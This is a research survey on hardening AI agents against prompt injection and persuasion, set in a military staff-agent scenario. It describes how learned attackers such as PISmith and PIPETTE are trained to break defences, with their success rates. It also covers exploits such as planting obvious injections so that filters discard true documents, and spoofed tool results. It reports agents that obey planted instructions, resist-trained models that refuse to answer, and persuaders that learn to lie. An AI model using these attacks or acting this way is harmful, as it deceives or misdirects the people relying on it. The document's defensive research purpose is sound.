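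The same group found a similar result in an earlier experiment. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe RETA, the forerunner of PIPETTE, in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. In a pilot, they added RL-Hammer's attacks to a training set of static ones. One unfamiliar family of attacks then succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7% before any training, although the average across all the unfamiliar families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%.

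### Why attackers repeat themselves

He and colleagues blame mode collapse, the same narrowing that OpenAI saw when its attacker faced a single defender. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen. It was designed to test strong defences, which stop nearly every early attack. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the attacker copies its few successes so closely that it stops exploring before it finds a method that works widely.

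PISmith counters this by giving extra weight to rare successes and adding a bonus for entropy, which measures how unpredictable the attacker's next word is. The weight of the bonus, *β*, depends on the attacker's recent success rate, *r̄*:

$$\beta(\bar r)=\beta_{\text{base}}+(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\text{base}})\,\frac{\tau-\bar r}{\tau}\qquad\text{when }\bar r<\tau$$

The bonus is largest when every attack fails. It shrinks as the success rate approaches the threshold *τ* and stays at its base value above it. This makes sense for breaking a defence. Against the 8-billion-parameter version of the injection-resistant model Meta-SecAlign, PISmith's single attempts succeeded 87% of the time on average across 13 sets of tasks, compared with 48% for RL-Hammer and 5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. But the schedule is poorly suited to producing training data, because the pressure to explore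 eases just when the attacker has found an attack that works, and repeating that attack then earns the full reward.

RL-Hammer's developers tried rewarding variety directly. They measured how many words two attacks shared, or how far apart their embeddings were (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). According to He and colleagues, the developers found that the attacker could earn these rewards by changing capital letters, rewording sentences or adding irrelevant text. Names, addresses and account numbers also make up much of an injection, so the same trick can look new when the attacker uses it on another task, and two different tricks can look alike when they involve the same bank account.

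*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that an attacker trained with a diversity reward over several steps produced more varied injections. It also discusses how hard diversity is to measure.

### Paying the attacker for new strategies

Suppose the enemy attacks the brigade's staff agent by planting text in three documents. In a road survey, the enemy falsely claims that the agent has finished its summary, then gives it another job. In a weather bulletin, the enemy makes the same false claim in completely different words. In a supply list, the enemy presents its request as one of the brigade's routine duties. A reward for new wording would go to all three attacks, although the second uses the same trick as the first.

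PIPETTE compares strategies instead. Whenever an attack succeeds, a language model describes each technique in it, leaving out details specific to the task. An embedding model turns each description into a list of numbers, and PIPETTE looks for a small set of components that can be combined to rebuild all the descriptions:

$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\;\tfrac12\lVert X-D\Gamma\rVert_F^2+\alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_1$$

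The columns of *X* are the descriptions, the columns of *D* are the components, and *Γ* records how much of each component goes into each description. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the descriptions from the components. The second, weighted by *α*, penalises using many components, so each description uses only a few. He and colleagues used 32 components and called the set a strategy dictionary.

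PIPETTE then finds the components that best match each new attack, and a language model rates how completely they explain it. Rescaling the rating gives a score *E* between 0 and 1. The attacker's extra reward is

$$r_{\text{new}}=h\,(1-E)$$

where *h* is 1 if the attack hijacks the agent and 0 if it does not. If the dictionary already contains the false claim of completion, *E* is close to 1 for the weather bulletin, which earns almost nothing extra. For the supply list *E* is close to 0, so it earns nearly the full bonus. An attack that combines both tricks falls somewhere in between. Because of *h*, the attacker cannot collect the bonus by writing strange text that does not work.

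The bonus matters most once the attacker is winning. If all six attempts at a task succeed, the ordinary reward is the same for each and the attacker learns nothing from it. But if just one attempt uses an entirely new strategy, its bonus is about 2.2 standard deviations above the group's average and the others' are about 0.4 below, so the attacker still learns to vary its strategy.

PIPETTE rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps, adding strategies that the old version explained poorly. It also keeps the earlier strategies, so the attacker cannot earn the bonus again by returning to an old one.

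PIPETTE's attacker broke 70.54% of the practice tasks on Qwen3-4B and produced 8,299 attacks, more than either rival. Its collection also gave the best defence in all four setups, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. Against this defence, the most successful attack hijacked 8, 1, 4 and 2 of the 40 tasks, in the order of the table above.

To test whether variety accounted for the improvement, He and colleagues built a dictionary from each collection and scored how well it explained unfamiliar ChatInject attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early. PIPETTE's reached about 0.60. This fits their explanation, but nobody has compared the model's ratings with human judgement, and PIPETTE's attacker had trained on the same kind of score. PIPETTE also sampled 12 tasks at each training step while the other generators sampled four,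 which could have produced some of the variety. Running PISmith with 12 tasks per step would help to test this. He and colleagues acknowledge that narrow coverage may not be the only cause of the weaker defences.

### Scoring each word instead of the whole run

Even with varied attacks, an agent can learn the wrong behaviour if the feedback is too coarse. In the usual method, the agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing the user's task without obeying the attack, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the staff agent reads the road survey carefully, lists three bridges correctly and then obeys the attacker's instruction to leave out the northern road. It gets 0, and the update discourages everything it wrote in that run, including the correct list of bridges. An agent that stops at the first odd sentence also gets 0, so the reward does not favour carrying on and risking a mistake over stopping.

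RETA scored resisting the attack and finishing the task separately, so an agent could even be rewarded for stopping. When He and colleagues examined RETA's failures, they found agents that refused to use information the user had told them to look up, and agents that described an instruction as untrusted and then carried it out.

Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, developed a way to score each token (a word or part of one). The agent answers a request that comes with a poisoned document. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees the document without the planted text, then scores every token of the answer:

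$$A_t=\log p_{\text{clean}}(z_t)-\log p_{\text{attacked}}(z_t)$$

Here $p_{\text{attacked}}$ is the probability the agent gave to token $z_t$, and $p_{\text{clean}}$ is the probability the frozen copy gives it. If the agent gave the first word of an obedient sentence a probability of 40% and the frozen copy gives it 0.1%, the score is about −6, which strongly discourages that word. The words that list the bridges are about equally likely in both cases, so their scores are close to zero.

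PIPETTE uses a related method called self-distillation, in which the agent learns from a better-informed version of itself. During training, the developer knows which text is planted. The agent's answer is scored under two notes, one telling the agent to ignore that text and one telling it to obey:

$$r_t=\log\frac{p(y_t\mid\text{told to ignore})}{p(y_t\mid\text{told to obey})}$$

A token $y_t$ earns credit if it is more likely under the first note and loses credit if it is more likely under the second. PIPETTE adds this credit or penalty as a small correction to the score for the whole run.

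PIPETTE also trains the agent to write out two checks before it acts. The agent first checks the latest material for any attempt to redirect it, then confirms that each planned action serves the user's request. SecOPD trains an agent to continue as though the planted text were absent, which Peng and colleagues concede could hamper detectors that read the agent's reasoning. PIPETTE's written checks would better serve a commander who wants to know about tampering.

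He and colleagues added these parts one at a time on Qwen3-4B, using ChatInject as the attack.

| Training on PIPETTE's attacks | Attack success | Utility under attack | Clean tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| One reward per run | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| With written checks | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| With token scores as well | 1.4% | 58.1% | 64.9% |

A single reward per run provided most of the protection and raised utility under attack by about 14 points. The written checks raised it by another 11 points. Adding token scores raised the number of clean tasks finished from 59 to 63 out of 97, which could easily be due to chance.

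Peng and colleagues have stronger evidence for token scores. They trained versions of the larger Qwen3.6-27B on the same data with different kinds of feedback, then trained a separate PISmith attacker against each version. Given ten attempts per task, the attackers succeeded on 61.2% of tasks against the version trained with one reward per answer, and on 9.0% against the version trained with token scores.

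### Results against static attacks, and the cost of a filter

The complete PIPETTE system stopped almost all static attacks. In the AgentDojo tasks, five unfamiliar kinds of static attack succeeded against the hardened Qwen3-4B 0.48% of the time on average. The hardened model finished 57.9% of its attacked tasks, compared with 44.5% for the original model.

A filter can block slightly more attacks than PIPETTE but leave the agent able to finish far fewer tasks. PromptGuard, a separate model that checks for suspicious text, discards the whole document if it finds any. Of 420 ChatInject attacks, 1 got past PromptGuard and 6 succeeded against PIPETTE. But the agent behind PromptGuard finished only 68 of the 420 tasks, while PIPETTE's finished 244. PromptGuard also let through 31% of attacks of another kind.

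With such a filter, the brigade would lose the road survey's true information along with the planted instruction. An enemy could exploit this by planting an obvious injection in any document it wanted the staff agent to ignore.

CaMeL, another alternative, has the agent write its plan from the user's request before it reads any outside material, which makes it harder for planted text to add a step. Static attacks succeeded against it 1.7% of the time on average, but it finished only 37.1% of attacked tasks. Fixed plans work badly when the next step depends on what a document says, as it often does in intelligence work.

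### How much adaptive testing changes the picture

Static tests had already made defences look stronger than they were. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. In the original tests, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and chose whichever method seemed most likely to work. They also held a contest with more than 500 people, who together broke every scenario in a selected set. An automated search broke 69% of the same scenarios.

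The study's three training-based defences failed as badly as the rest. They had learned to resist particular attacks, and an attacker that could keep searching found others. Nasr and colleagues concluded that adversarial training gives meaningful robustness only when an algorithm optimises the attacks during training, as in Mądry and colleagues' inner maximum, and even then only against the kinds of attack the algorithm searches.

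SecOPD complicates that conclusion. Peng and colleagues used about 19,000 ordinary training examples, most of which had an instruction inserted at the start or end of a document, and no attacker that learned during training. PISmith's attacks still succeeded on only 9.0% of tasks, compared with 94.0% when the same model was trained on the same data with Meta-SecAlign's method. At least in this case, better feedback made up for much of the lack of variety in the attacks.

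He and colleagues tried to improve the attacks and the feedback, then tested the hardened agents with adaptive attacks. The table shows how often the genetic search, the stronger of their two adaptive methods, succeeded on the 40 difficult tasks.

| Model | Original model | Earlier trained defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
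| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | 92.5% (instruction hierarchy, already built into the original) | 10.0% |

These are large improvements, although PIPETTE had the advantage over SecOPD of training on agent tasks similar to those in the test. PIPETTE also reduced Qwen3.6-27B's utility under attack from 97.5% to 90.0%.

The attacker in this test was fairly weak. The model rewriting the injections had only 4 billion parameters, and it beat the undefended Llama-8B on 7 of the 40 tasks. Results for Meta-SecAlign show how much the choice of attacker can matter. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded against it 96% of the time, and PISmith's single attempts 87%. In *Learning to Inject* (2026), another learned attacker succeeded 21.9% of the time against a 70-billion-parameter version, on which fixed templates never worked. The genetic search in the table succeeded 12.5% of the time. The tasks and model sizes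 differed, so differences between attackers do not explain the whole range, but PIPETTE's 2.5% to 10% is probably closer to a minimum than to what a determined adversary would achieve.

RETA's test was broader and included PISmith and RL-Hammer attackers trained against it. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time. Nobody has reported the same test for PIPETTE.

Comparisons between static and adaptive results also need care. In the RETA paper, the average of each defence's worst result on Qwen3-4B rose from 21.7% under static attacks to 41.8% under adaptive ones. Part of that rise is probably due to the choice of tasks, because the static figure covered 420 tasks, while the adaptive figure covered only 40, selected for being vulnerable.

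PIPETTE's attacker trains only against the original model, and the defender trains afterwards. CoER's attacker keeps responding as the defender changes, so it may find weaknesses that the defender's training creates. He et al. leave repeated rounds to future work and worry that an attacker starting from the original model would succeed too rarely against a hardened agent to learn much.

Like GPT-Red's training, PIPETTE's written checks would miss the informant's lie about the bridging equipment, which contains no instruction.

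## Persuasion training: resisting false claims while accepting true ones

The defences described so far mostly teach an agent that instructions in a document have no authority. That does not help with the fuel argument at the river, which contained no instructions, only correct figures. But the agent can't ignore all arguments, because some will be corrections from its own side.

### Sellers that try to sway buying agents

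*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI buyers respond to dishonest sellers. In this simulated market, built at Microsoft, some agents shop for customers and others represent restaurants or contractors. A customer might want a particular dish and outdoor seating. The buying agent searches, messages businesses, receives offers and pays for one. An order is worth nothing if it lacks anything the customer asked for.

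Some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, using three tactics familiar from advertising (fake awards, invented reviews and scare stories about rivals) and two prompt injections, one of them written as an emergency alert. The five tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, although the emergency injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B did much worse, and injections often diverted all their payments to the manipulator. Fake awards and invented reviews, which contained no instructions, also won extra payments from GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

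Every model also favoured whichever offer came first, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Even Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some tests. An adversary could exploit this bias by getting its message in first. At the river, for example, the informant's message arrives hours before the drone takes its photograph.

The sellers' tactics were fixed, and no agent learned from earlier sales. Microsoft's researchers did two follow-ups in 2026. In one, *SocialReasoning-Bench*, agents arranged meetings for a user with a negotiator that wanted the opposite times. When the negotiator was manipulative, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 often refused to deal with it at all. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash got substantially worse meeting times. Telling agents to work hard for the user helped in ordinary negotiations, but it raised GPT-5.4's score by only 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

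Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, looked for tactics that a human tester would not think of. They had a language model turn 2,500 Wikipedia articles into about 30,000 bargaining tactics and tried them on an agent selling coffee beans that it valued at $4 each. GPT-5.1 never sold at a loss in 1,000 rounds without the tactics, but it did in 0.5% of rounds with them, compared with 0.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 17.1% for Qwen3-4B. The models resisted ordinary pressure but sometimes gave in to absurd claims, such as an invented treaty capping bean prices. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training concentrates on manipulation that works on people.

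The loss rate of one round in 200 is an average over all the tactics, so it understates the risk from an adversary, who could run the same search in private and use only the tactics that worked. A defender could use the search too, since outside articles are an easy source of the variety that PIPETTE's attacker had to learn.

### Training on branching arguments

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) introduces persuasion-balanced training, which teaches a model to keep a correct answer when someone argues against it and to drop a wrong one when someone corrects it.

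The training data come from arguments between two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, about trivia questions. Each model first answers alone, because otherwise the second tends to copy the first. They then take turns as persuader and listener. The persuader writes one reply that appeals to logic, one that appeals to emotion and one that tries to establish the persuader's credibility. The listener writes one reply when instructed to be accepting and another when instructed to resist. Every reply starts its own branch, so a single question produces a tree of conversations. A branch ends when the models agree or after four turns.

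Each reply *y* then gets a score:

$$s(y)=\text{correct}(y)+\sum_{y'\in c(y)}s(y')$$

Here correct(*y*) is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise, and *c*(*y*) is the set of replies that directly follow it. A reply therefore earns credit both for being right and for leading to right answers later.

One of the questions asks when Rolls-Royce acquired Bentley, which was in 1931. Suppose the listener answers correctly and the persuader insists on 1998. If the listener keeps its answer, its reply scores 1, plus 2 if two of the persuader's next three replies accept 1931. If the listener switches to 1998, the models agree on the wrong year, the branch ends and the reply scores 0. The two replies form a preference pair in which the reply that keeps 1931 is preferred. When the listener starts out wrong and the persuader is right, the pair should favour accepting the correction.

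The formula does not guarantee that. A listener that accepts a correction at once ends the branch with a score of 1, while one that wrongly refuses scores 0 for its own reply but could gain 3 points if the persuader gives the right answer in all three of its next replies. The refusal would then score higher. The trained models did learn to accept corrections, so such pairs can't have dominated, but averaging the later scores would have been safer than adding them.

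Stengel-Eskin and colleagues keep only pairs whose answers really differ, and discard some of the resisting pairs, which are more common, so that both kinds are equally represented. They first train the model to imitate the preferred replies. They then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^l\mid x)}\right)$$

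Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y^w$ is the preferred reply, and $y^l$ is the rejected one. The probability of a reply is $\pi_\theta$ under the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ under a frozen earlier copy. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly differences from the frozen copy count. The loss falls as the ratio of the preferred reply's probability to the rejected reply's probability rises in the model relative to the frozen copy.

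### What happens when a model learns only to resist

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also trained versions on only one kind of pair to see whether both were necessary. The table gives average results for Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model they trained. The second column shows how often a persistent opponent persuaded the model to accept misinformation. The third shows trivia accuracy before and after a user said the answer seemed wrong and asked whether the model was sure. The last two columns come from a test in which half the challenges were wrong and half were right.

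| Training | Misinformed | Accuracy before and after the challenge | Kept a right answer | Accepted a correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1%, then 40.1% | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| Accepting only | 85.8% | 65.2%, then 55.7% | 41.7% | 66.2% |
| Resisting only | 15.1% | 43.9%, then 43.5% | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| Both | 22.7% | 73.2%, then 73.4% | 80.4% | 68.7% |

The model trained only to resist persuasion did best against misinformation and hardly ever flip-flopped. But it accepted only 13.7% of corrections, and its trivia score fell by almost 30 points because in some training runs it learned to refuse to answer. In the mixed test, it was no better than the untrained model at keeping right answers, although resist-only training did help the two smaller models. Balanced training ended flip-flopping without lowering accuracy, but the model accepted somewhat more misinformation than it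 did after resist-only training.

These models are now outdated. The mixed test used arguments generated in the same way as the training data. The misinformation test is better evidence that the training generalises, because its questions came from other datasets.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then paired the 70-billion-parameter model with the 8-billion-parameter one. The models answered separately and then discussed the question. Without training, the result depended heavily on which model went first, because the first speaker is the first to read the other's answer and reconsider. When the strong model went first, the weak one often persuaded it to abandon the right answer. The difference in accuracy between the two orders was 82% of the gap between the models' solo scores. Balanced training of the strong model cut that share to 18% and raised the team's average accuracy from 71.7% to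 74.2%. On a set of commonsense questions, the difference between the orders fell from 5.3 points to 0.8.

That result matters for the Networked Staff, where a weak logistics agent could make a strong intelligence agent less accurate. But both models in the experiment were trying to answer correctly, and a logistics agent under enemy control would choose its arguments more carefully.

### Why plausibility is not enough

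Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also investigated what made a trained 8-billion-parameter model change its answer. They could predict with 96% accuracy whether it would switch, and almost all of that accuracy came from the probabilities the model assigned to its current answer and to the alternative. How confident the other side sounded made no significant difference.

A commander would want the agent to ignore tone. But comparing plausibility works for trivia because the answer is usually in the model's training data, which can't include where the enemy's bridging equipment is this morning. A competent deception is also designed to be plausible, so an enemy that knows what the agent expects could easily fool an agent that switches to the likelier story. To judge claims like these, the agent needs to consider where they came from and what else supports them.

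### Newer models and longer conversations

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) extended balanced training to three rounds of persuasion. It used Llama-3.1-8B and again compared balanced training with training only to resist persuasion.

| Questions | Training | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | None | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| Knowledge | Resisting only | 6.6% | 14.4% |
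| Knowledge | Both | 73.5% | 89.4% |
| Safety | None | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Safety | Resisting only | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Safety | Both | 14.0% | 70.3% |

Balanced training worked well on safety questions, such as whether to help with something harmful, but on knowledge questions the model still gave up nearly three-quarters of its right answers. Telling the untrained model to be cautious made almost no difference there. A staff agent's work is closer to the knowledge questions, so the safety result offers little reassurance.

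How well such training works also seems to depend on the model. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, a 2026 study of persuasion over several turns, reports that adversarial fine-tuning raised Mistral-7B's robustness from 35.7% to 79.3% and GPT-4o-mini's to 98.6%. Llama models stayed below 14% even after training on their own failures.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes giving in to bare disagreement from changing an answer in response to a reference note. In one case, training Llama-3.1-8B to withstand pressure reduced how often it yielded by 33 percentage points, but also reduced how often it used good evidence by about 50. Training the model both to resist pressure and to use good evidence helped, but did not improve both in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

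Recent commercial models show a similar trade-off. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared four of them on exam questions, half of which the models had initially got wrong. Claude Opus 5 was harder to mislead than Claude Sonnet 5, partly because it was less likely to accept suggestions in general. Opus adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet. When a credible source made the suggestion, Opus adopted it 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet.

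Deferring to mistaken users and accepting true corrections may depend on some of the same parameters. Shapira and colleagues took two small open-weight models and set to zero 1,000 of the parameters that most supported agreeing with a mistaken user. The models then deferred less to users, but they also accepted fewer true corrections from reliable sources. Their other abilities hardly changed. Training may still be able to separate the two tendencies, since persuasion-balanced training improved both resistance to false claims and acceptance of true ones in its own tests. But anyone who reports lower gullibility should also report the effect on accepting corrections.

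Single-turn tests can also miss weaknesses. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), five turns of increasing scepticism about climate science made a Llama model less firm about established facts, though it also rejected myths more firmly.

An opponent that learns could give a defender longer and harder practice, but it might also make the defender more stubborn. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes persuaders that were rewarded for changing a listener's belief. When the listeners were stubborn, the persuaders went from making about one false claim per game to more than six. A defender trained only against such opponents would hear many lies and very few honest corrections, so it would also need to train with honest speakers, much as CoER's training includes tasks with no attack. Rewarding right answers may not be enough to keep the defender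 listening. The debating agents in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) stopped engaging with each other's reasoning until the researchers rewarded them for using phrases that showed engagement. However, an agent could learn to produce those phrases without listening any better.

### A correction from a colleague or an enemy

Suppose a brigade's staff agent estimates a 75% chance that the enemy will cross in the north. Someone using the brigade engineer officer's account then corrects the agent, saying that the enemy's bridging equipment is on the southern road. The sender may be the engineer, or the enemy may have taken over the account.

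Some invented numbers show how much the message should count. If the enemy is coming south, the real engineer would send it 40% of the time. If the enemy is coming north, the engineer would send it by mistake 4% of the time. An enemy in control of the account would send it 90% of the time when coming north and never when coming south. Let *q* be the chance that the enemy controls the account. Bayes' rule then gives

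$$\frac{P(\text{south}\mid\text{message})}{P(\text{north}\mid\text{message})}=\frac{0.25}{0.75}\times\frac{0.4\,(1-q)}{0.04\,(1-q)+0.9\,q}$$

The last fraction measures how strongly the message favours the south.

| Chance that the enemy controls the account | Strength of the message | Chance of a southern crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 77% |
| 5% | 4.6 | 60% |
| 10% | 2.9 | 49% |
| 29% | 1 | 25% |
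| 50% | 0.4 | 12% |

The brigade's loss is 3 from an unopposed northern crossing and 1 from an unopposed southern one, so the agent should recommend moving the reserve south only if the chance of a southern crossing is above 75%. The message is strong enough evidence for that only if the account is almost certainly secure. If the chance that the account is compromised is 29%, the message is not evidence either way, and if the chance is higher, the message is evidence for a northern crossing.

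At a 10% risk, the agent has good reason to look for more evidence. It could ask an officer to ring the engineer on a number already on file. If the call cut the risk to 1%, the chance of a southern crossing would rise from 49% to 73%. The agent could also ask for a drone to look for deep ruts on the southern road. If ruts were four times as likely with a real bridging column as without one, finding them would raise the chance from 49% to 79% without the phone call, or to 92% with it. The fourfold ratio is realistic only if the enemy would struggle to fake the ruts.

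A second copy of the message should not change the agent's estimate, because anyone willing to send it once could send it again. An agent that mistook three copies for three independent reports would put the chance of a southern crossing at 89% and move the reserve. Small models make a similar mistake. In Tan and colleagues' tests, simply restating a wrong answer persuaded the open-weight models 76% of the time, about as often as the best arguments did.

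An agent shouldn't treat urgency or confidence as evidence, since an adversary can write in any tone. Yet in *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), casually assertive replies persuaded models 84.5% of the time, whether the models had been right or wrong. An objection without evidence can still be a useful prompt for an agent to check its work. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) suggests that such an objection can help a model correct itself if it has room to reason before it answers.

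The agent also needs to know where a message really came from. Shapira and colleagues found that a result from a lookup tool was especially persuasive, but most models were persuaded nearly as much by a user who merely said the tool had given that result. An enemy could exploit this by writing that a drone had confirmed its story. The software that delivers messages should therefore record their origin separately, where the sender cannot edit it.

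Training could teach these distinctions with pairs of examples that give the same correction with different support. The agent should change its recommendation when the engineer confirms the message by phone, and keep it when the message is only repeated in capital letters. Persuasion-balanced training uses equal numbers of corrections to accept and corrections to resist. But most corrections inside a headquarters are honest, so an agent that expects half of them to be lies would raise false alarms, as an oversensitive detector does.

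Scoring is harder than it is for trivia. Shapira and colleagues argue that a change of mind should be judged by the evidence available at the time, because good evidence sometimes points to the wrong answer. If the engineer confirms the message but is mistaken, the agent was still right to listen, yet a reward based only on where the enemy crossed would punish it. Over thousands of exercises with a realistic mix of honest mistakes and lies, these errors should average out, but an army that trains on a few dozen would need officers to judge what the agent could have known.

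## Diplomacy: spotting a deceptive offer by what the sender would gain

Training an agent to resist false reports requires knowing which reports were false and what their senders wanted. Real wars rarely provide such records, but the board game Diplomacy does. Seven players each control a European power and compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who holds 18 wins. Each turn the players talk privately in pairs, then all reveal their orders at once. A unit can support another unit's move, even a rival's, so players need each other's help. Promises are not binding, so any offer may be a lie, but the orders soon show whether the sender kept their word.

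### Players who labelled their own lies

In 2020 Denis Peskov and colleagues published the private messages from 12 games of Diplomacy. Senders had marked whether each message was a lie, and recipients had marked the ones they suspected were lies. Senders labelled 842 of the 17,289 messages, or about 5%, as lies.

Recipients suspected only 20% of the lies, and only 25% of the messages they suspected were lies. A neural network that read the messages and accounted for each player's power did about as well, catching 17% of lies with a precision of 26%. That is still roughly five times better than picking messages at random.

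The labels don't cover all deception. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) points out that some top players deceive without saying anything untrue, as the logistics agent did at the river with its accurate figures. A broken promise is also not always a lie, because a player can mean a promise and then change plans. And a player who claims to have entered the wrong order by mistake may be lying to cover up a promise broken on purpose.

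### Cicero predicts moves instead of labelling lies

Meta's Cicero was the first AI agent to play Diplomacy at a human level with full negotiation. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown et al., 2022) describes how it combines a language model that writes messages with a planner that chooses moves. When Cicero receives a message, the planner uses both the conversation and the sender's interests to predict what the sender will do, and never decides whether the message is a lie.

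Suppose Cicero plays France and has a fleet guarding Brest, a supply centre. England has a fleet in the neighbouring English Channel and offers to withdraw it if France sends its own fleet into the Atlantic. England could then attack the empty port instead of withdrawing. The table gives invented values for each player's expected score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | England withdraws | England attacks Brest |
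|---|---|---|
| France's fleet leaves | France 0.24, England 0.20 | France 0.12, England 0.27 |
| France's fleet stays | France 0.20, England 0.18 | France 0.18, England 0.17 |

In simplified form, with France's move held fixed, Cicero's prediction is

$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

*τ*(*a*) is the probability that a person would play move *a* after that conversation, as estimated by a model trained on human games. *Q*(*a*) is the move's value to the player making it, and *λ* sets how closely the prediction follows human play. Suppose people who make this offer withdraw 90% of the time, and *λ* is 0.02. If France's fleet leaves, attacking is worth 0.07 more to England than withdrawing, which multiplies the odds of an attack by about 33 and raises its predicted probability from 10% to 79%. If withdrawing were worth 0.26 to England instead of 0.20, the predicted probability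 of an attack would be only 15%.

France can now choose without having to decide whether England is lying. If France leaves, it gains 0.04 if England withdraws and loses 0.06 if England attacks, so it should leave only if the chance of an attack is below 40%.

Bakhtin and colleagues show the planner doing something similar in a real position. Cicero, playing France, proposed a truce to England. In one version, England agreed, and Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would retreat and pulled back its fleet and armies. In a second version, England answered with hostility, and Cicero predicted an attack and struck first. In a third, England agreed but asked Cicero to vacate two territories. Cicero withdrew its fleet but kept its armies on the coast, because giving up the territories would have left it too exposed.

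In 40 anonymous online games in 2022, Cicero averaged a score of 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. This is weak evidence that it was good at handling lies. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites *More Victories, Less Cooperation* as finding that Cicero won mainly through better strategy, not better communication.

Cicero also considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves and did not model how a message might affect a relationship later in the game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which discusses professional players' encounters with Cicero, explains that players have to lie sparingly because each lie makes the victim less likely to trust them again. Cicero's planner did not represent the tactic of preserving credibility for one large betrayal.

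### Bait, switch and edge

Cicero's predictions help it play, but a person who receives an offer may want a warning about it. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a detector called CTRL-D, which uses Cicero's value function to estimate how good a set of moves is for each player. Cicero learned this function through reinforcement learning in games against itself, with a penalty for straying too far from human play.

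CTRL-D first translates an offer into moves. A parser turns the sentence into a diagram of who does what to whom, and a program converts the diagram into game orders. England's message becomes one order that England wants from France (the fleet leaves Brest) and one that England promises to give (the fleet leaves the Channel). Cicero supplies the move France would otherwise make, and CTRL-D also considers a move England might make instead of the promised one.

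It then calculates three quantities. The recipient is *i* and the sender is *j*. A hat marks a move in the offer, and a plain *a* marks the move the player would make otherwise.

$$\text{bait}=u_i(\hat a_i,\hat a_j)-u_i(a_i,\hat a_j)$$

$$\text{switch}=u_i(\hat a_i,\hat a_j)-u_i(\hat a_i,a_j)$$

$$\text{edge}=u_j(\hat a_i,a_j)-u_j(a_i,a_j)$$

Bait is what the recipient gains by accepting if the sender keeps the promise. For France that is 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04. Switch is how much worse off a recipient that accepts is if the sender breaks the promise rather than keeping it, here 0.24 − 0.12 = 0.12. Edge is what a lying sender gains from being believed. England gets 0.27 from attacking an empty port and 0.17 from attacking a guarded one, so its edge is 0.10. An offer that scores high on all three is attractive to the recipient, dangerous to accept, and profitable for a lying sender.

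None of these quantities measures how much England gains by breaking its promise instead of keeping it, which is the comparison that drove Cicero's prediction. If a kept promise were worth 0.26 to England, the attack would be much less tempting, but bait, switch and edge would stay the same. The value function can already calculate this gain, so it would be easy to add as a fourth quantity.

Finally, a small neural network estimates the probability that the message is a lie. Its inputs are the three numbers and a numerical summary of the message's wording from BERT, an older language model. Wongkamjan and colleagues trained the network on 344 messages for which experts had written out the proposed moves, plus another 1,500 that the parser had handled. The 344 contained 59 lies but only 28 proposals, so few of the training examples were offers translated by experts.

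In one example, Austria asks its ally Italy to help it hold Serbia against Turkey, but plans to take Trieste. The bait is 0.054, the switch 0.102 and the edge 0.011. A human player might well help an ally in trouble without thinking further. The small edge shows that the sender's motive can look weak even when the offer is a lie.

### How well the detector works

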